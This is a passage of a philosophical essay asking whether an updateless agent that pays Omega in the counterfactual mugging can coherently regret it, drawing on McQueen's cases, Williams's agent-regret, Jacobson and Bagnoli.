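If the police figures were secret, a payer who has fallen for a swindler resembles Sam and should simply stop paying. If the payer could have found the figures with one telephone call, it resembles David.

McQueen's view gives a less clear answer about a payer that was merely unlucky, because this payer already knew that the coin had landed tails when it decided. But McQueen ties justification to the person's own values and commitments at the time. An updateless agent that paid acted on principles it accepted, so it seems it should reject any regret. A follower of CDT who paid because a friend kept urging him to is more like Joe, another of McQueen's examples. Joe wanted to study music but studied physics to please his parents, and his regret is appropriate because his choice never reflected his own values.

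An updateless payer might later be persuaded that CDT is correct. McQueen's closest case is Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker who now wishes she had spent her life as an environmental activist. She has good reason to change careers, but no reason to reproach her younger self, who enjoyed finance and thought it worthwhile. The comparison is imperfect because Kim's values have changed, whereas the payer may have found a flaw in an argument, one it could have noticed earlier. If so, its regret would be more like David's.

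All of this concerns regret as self-reproach. Williams thought people could also reasonably regret what they had done when they were not at fault. In his best-known example, a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will feel something a horrified bystander does not, because he was the one driving. Williams called this agent-regret. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* explains that most writers deny that the driver should feel guilty, since guilt involves accepting that one acted wrongly. He may still think "if only I had taken another road" without finding fault in how he drove.

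The payer's loss differs from the driver's accident in two ways. The payer handed over its money knowing it would get nothing back, whereas the driver neither chose nor foresaw the child's death. The driver also harmed someone else, which is a large part of what makes agent-regret painful, while the payer lost only its own $100. But suppose a man had set the $100 aside for his daughter's birthday present. If he pays Omega, he might well feel that he owes her an apology and should make it up to her, although he still thinks paying was right. A neighbour who heard the story might feel sorry for the girl but would have nothing to apologise for.

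Philosophers disagree about whether regret must concern a mistake. Daniel Jacobson defines agent-regret as a feeling about one's own errors, so a payer that chose correctly would have no error to regret. Carla Bagnoli holds that people can regret giving up a valuable alternative that they had reason to choose. Her account fits the payer better than the lorry driver's case does, because keeping the $100 was a real option that the payer had some reason to choose. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* holds that we need not choose between such accounts, since people ordinarily use the word "regret" for all of these feelings.

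If a person can regret a loss that came from a good choice, an updateless payer can feel regret without contradicting themselves. The father can be sorry that the money for his daughter's present went to Omega, and sorry that he was the one who gave it away. He would contradict his policy only if he also wished he had refused.
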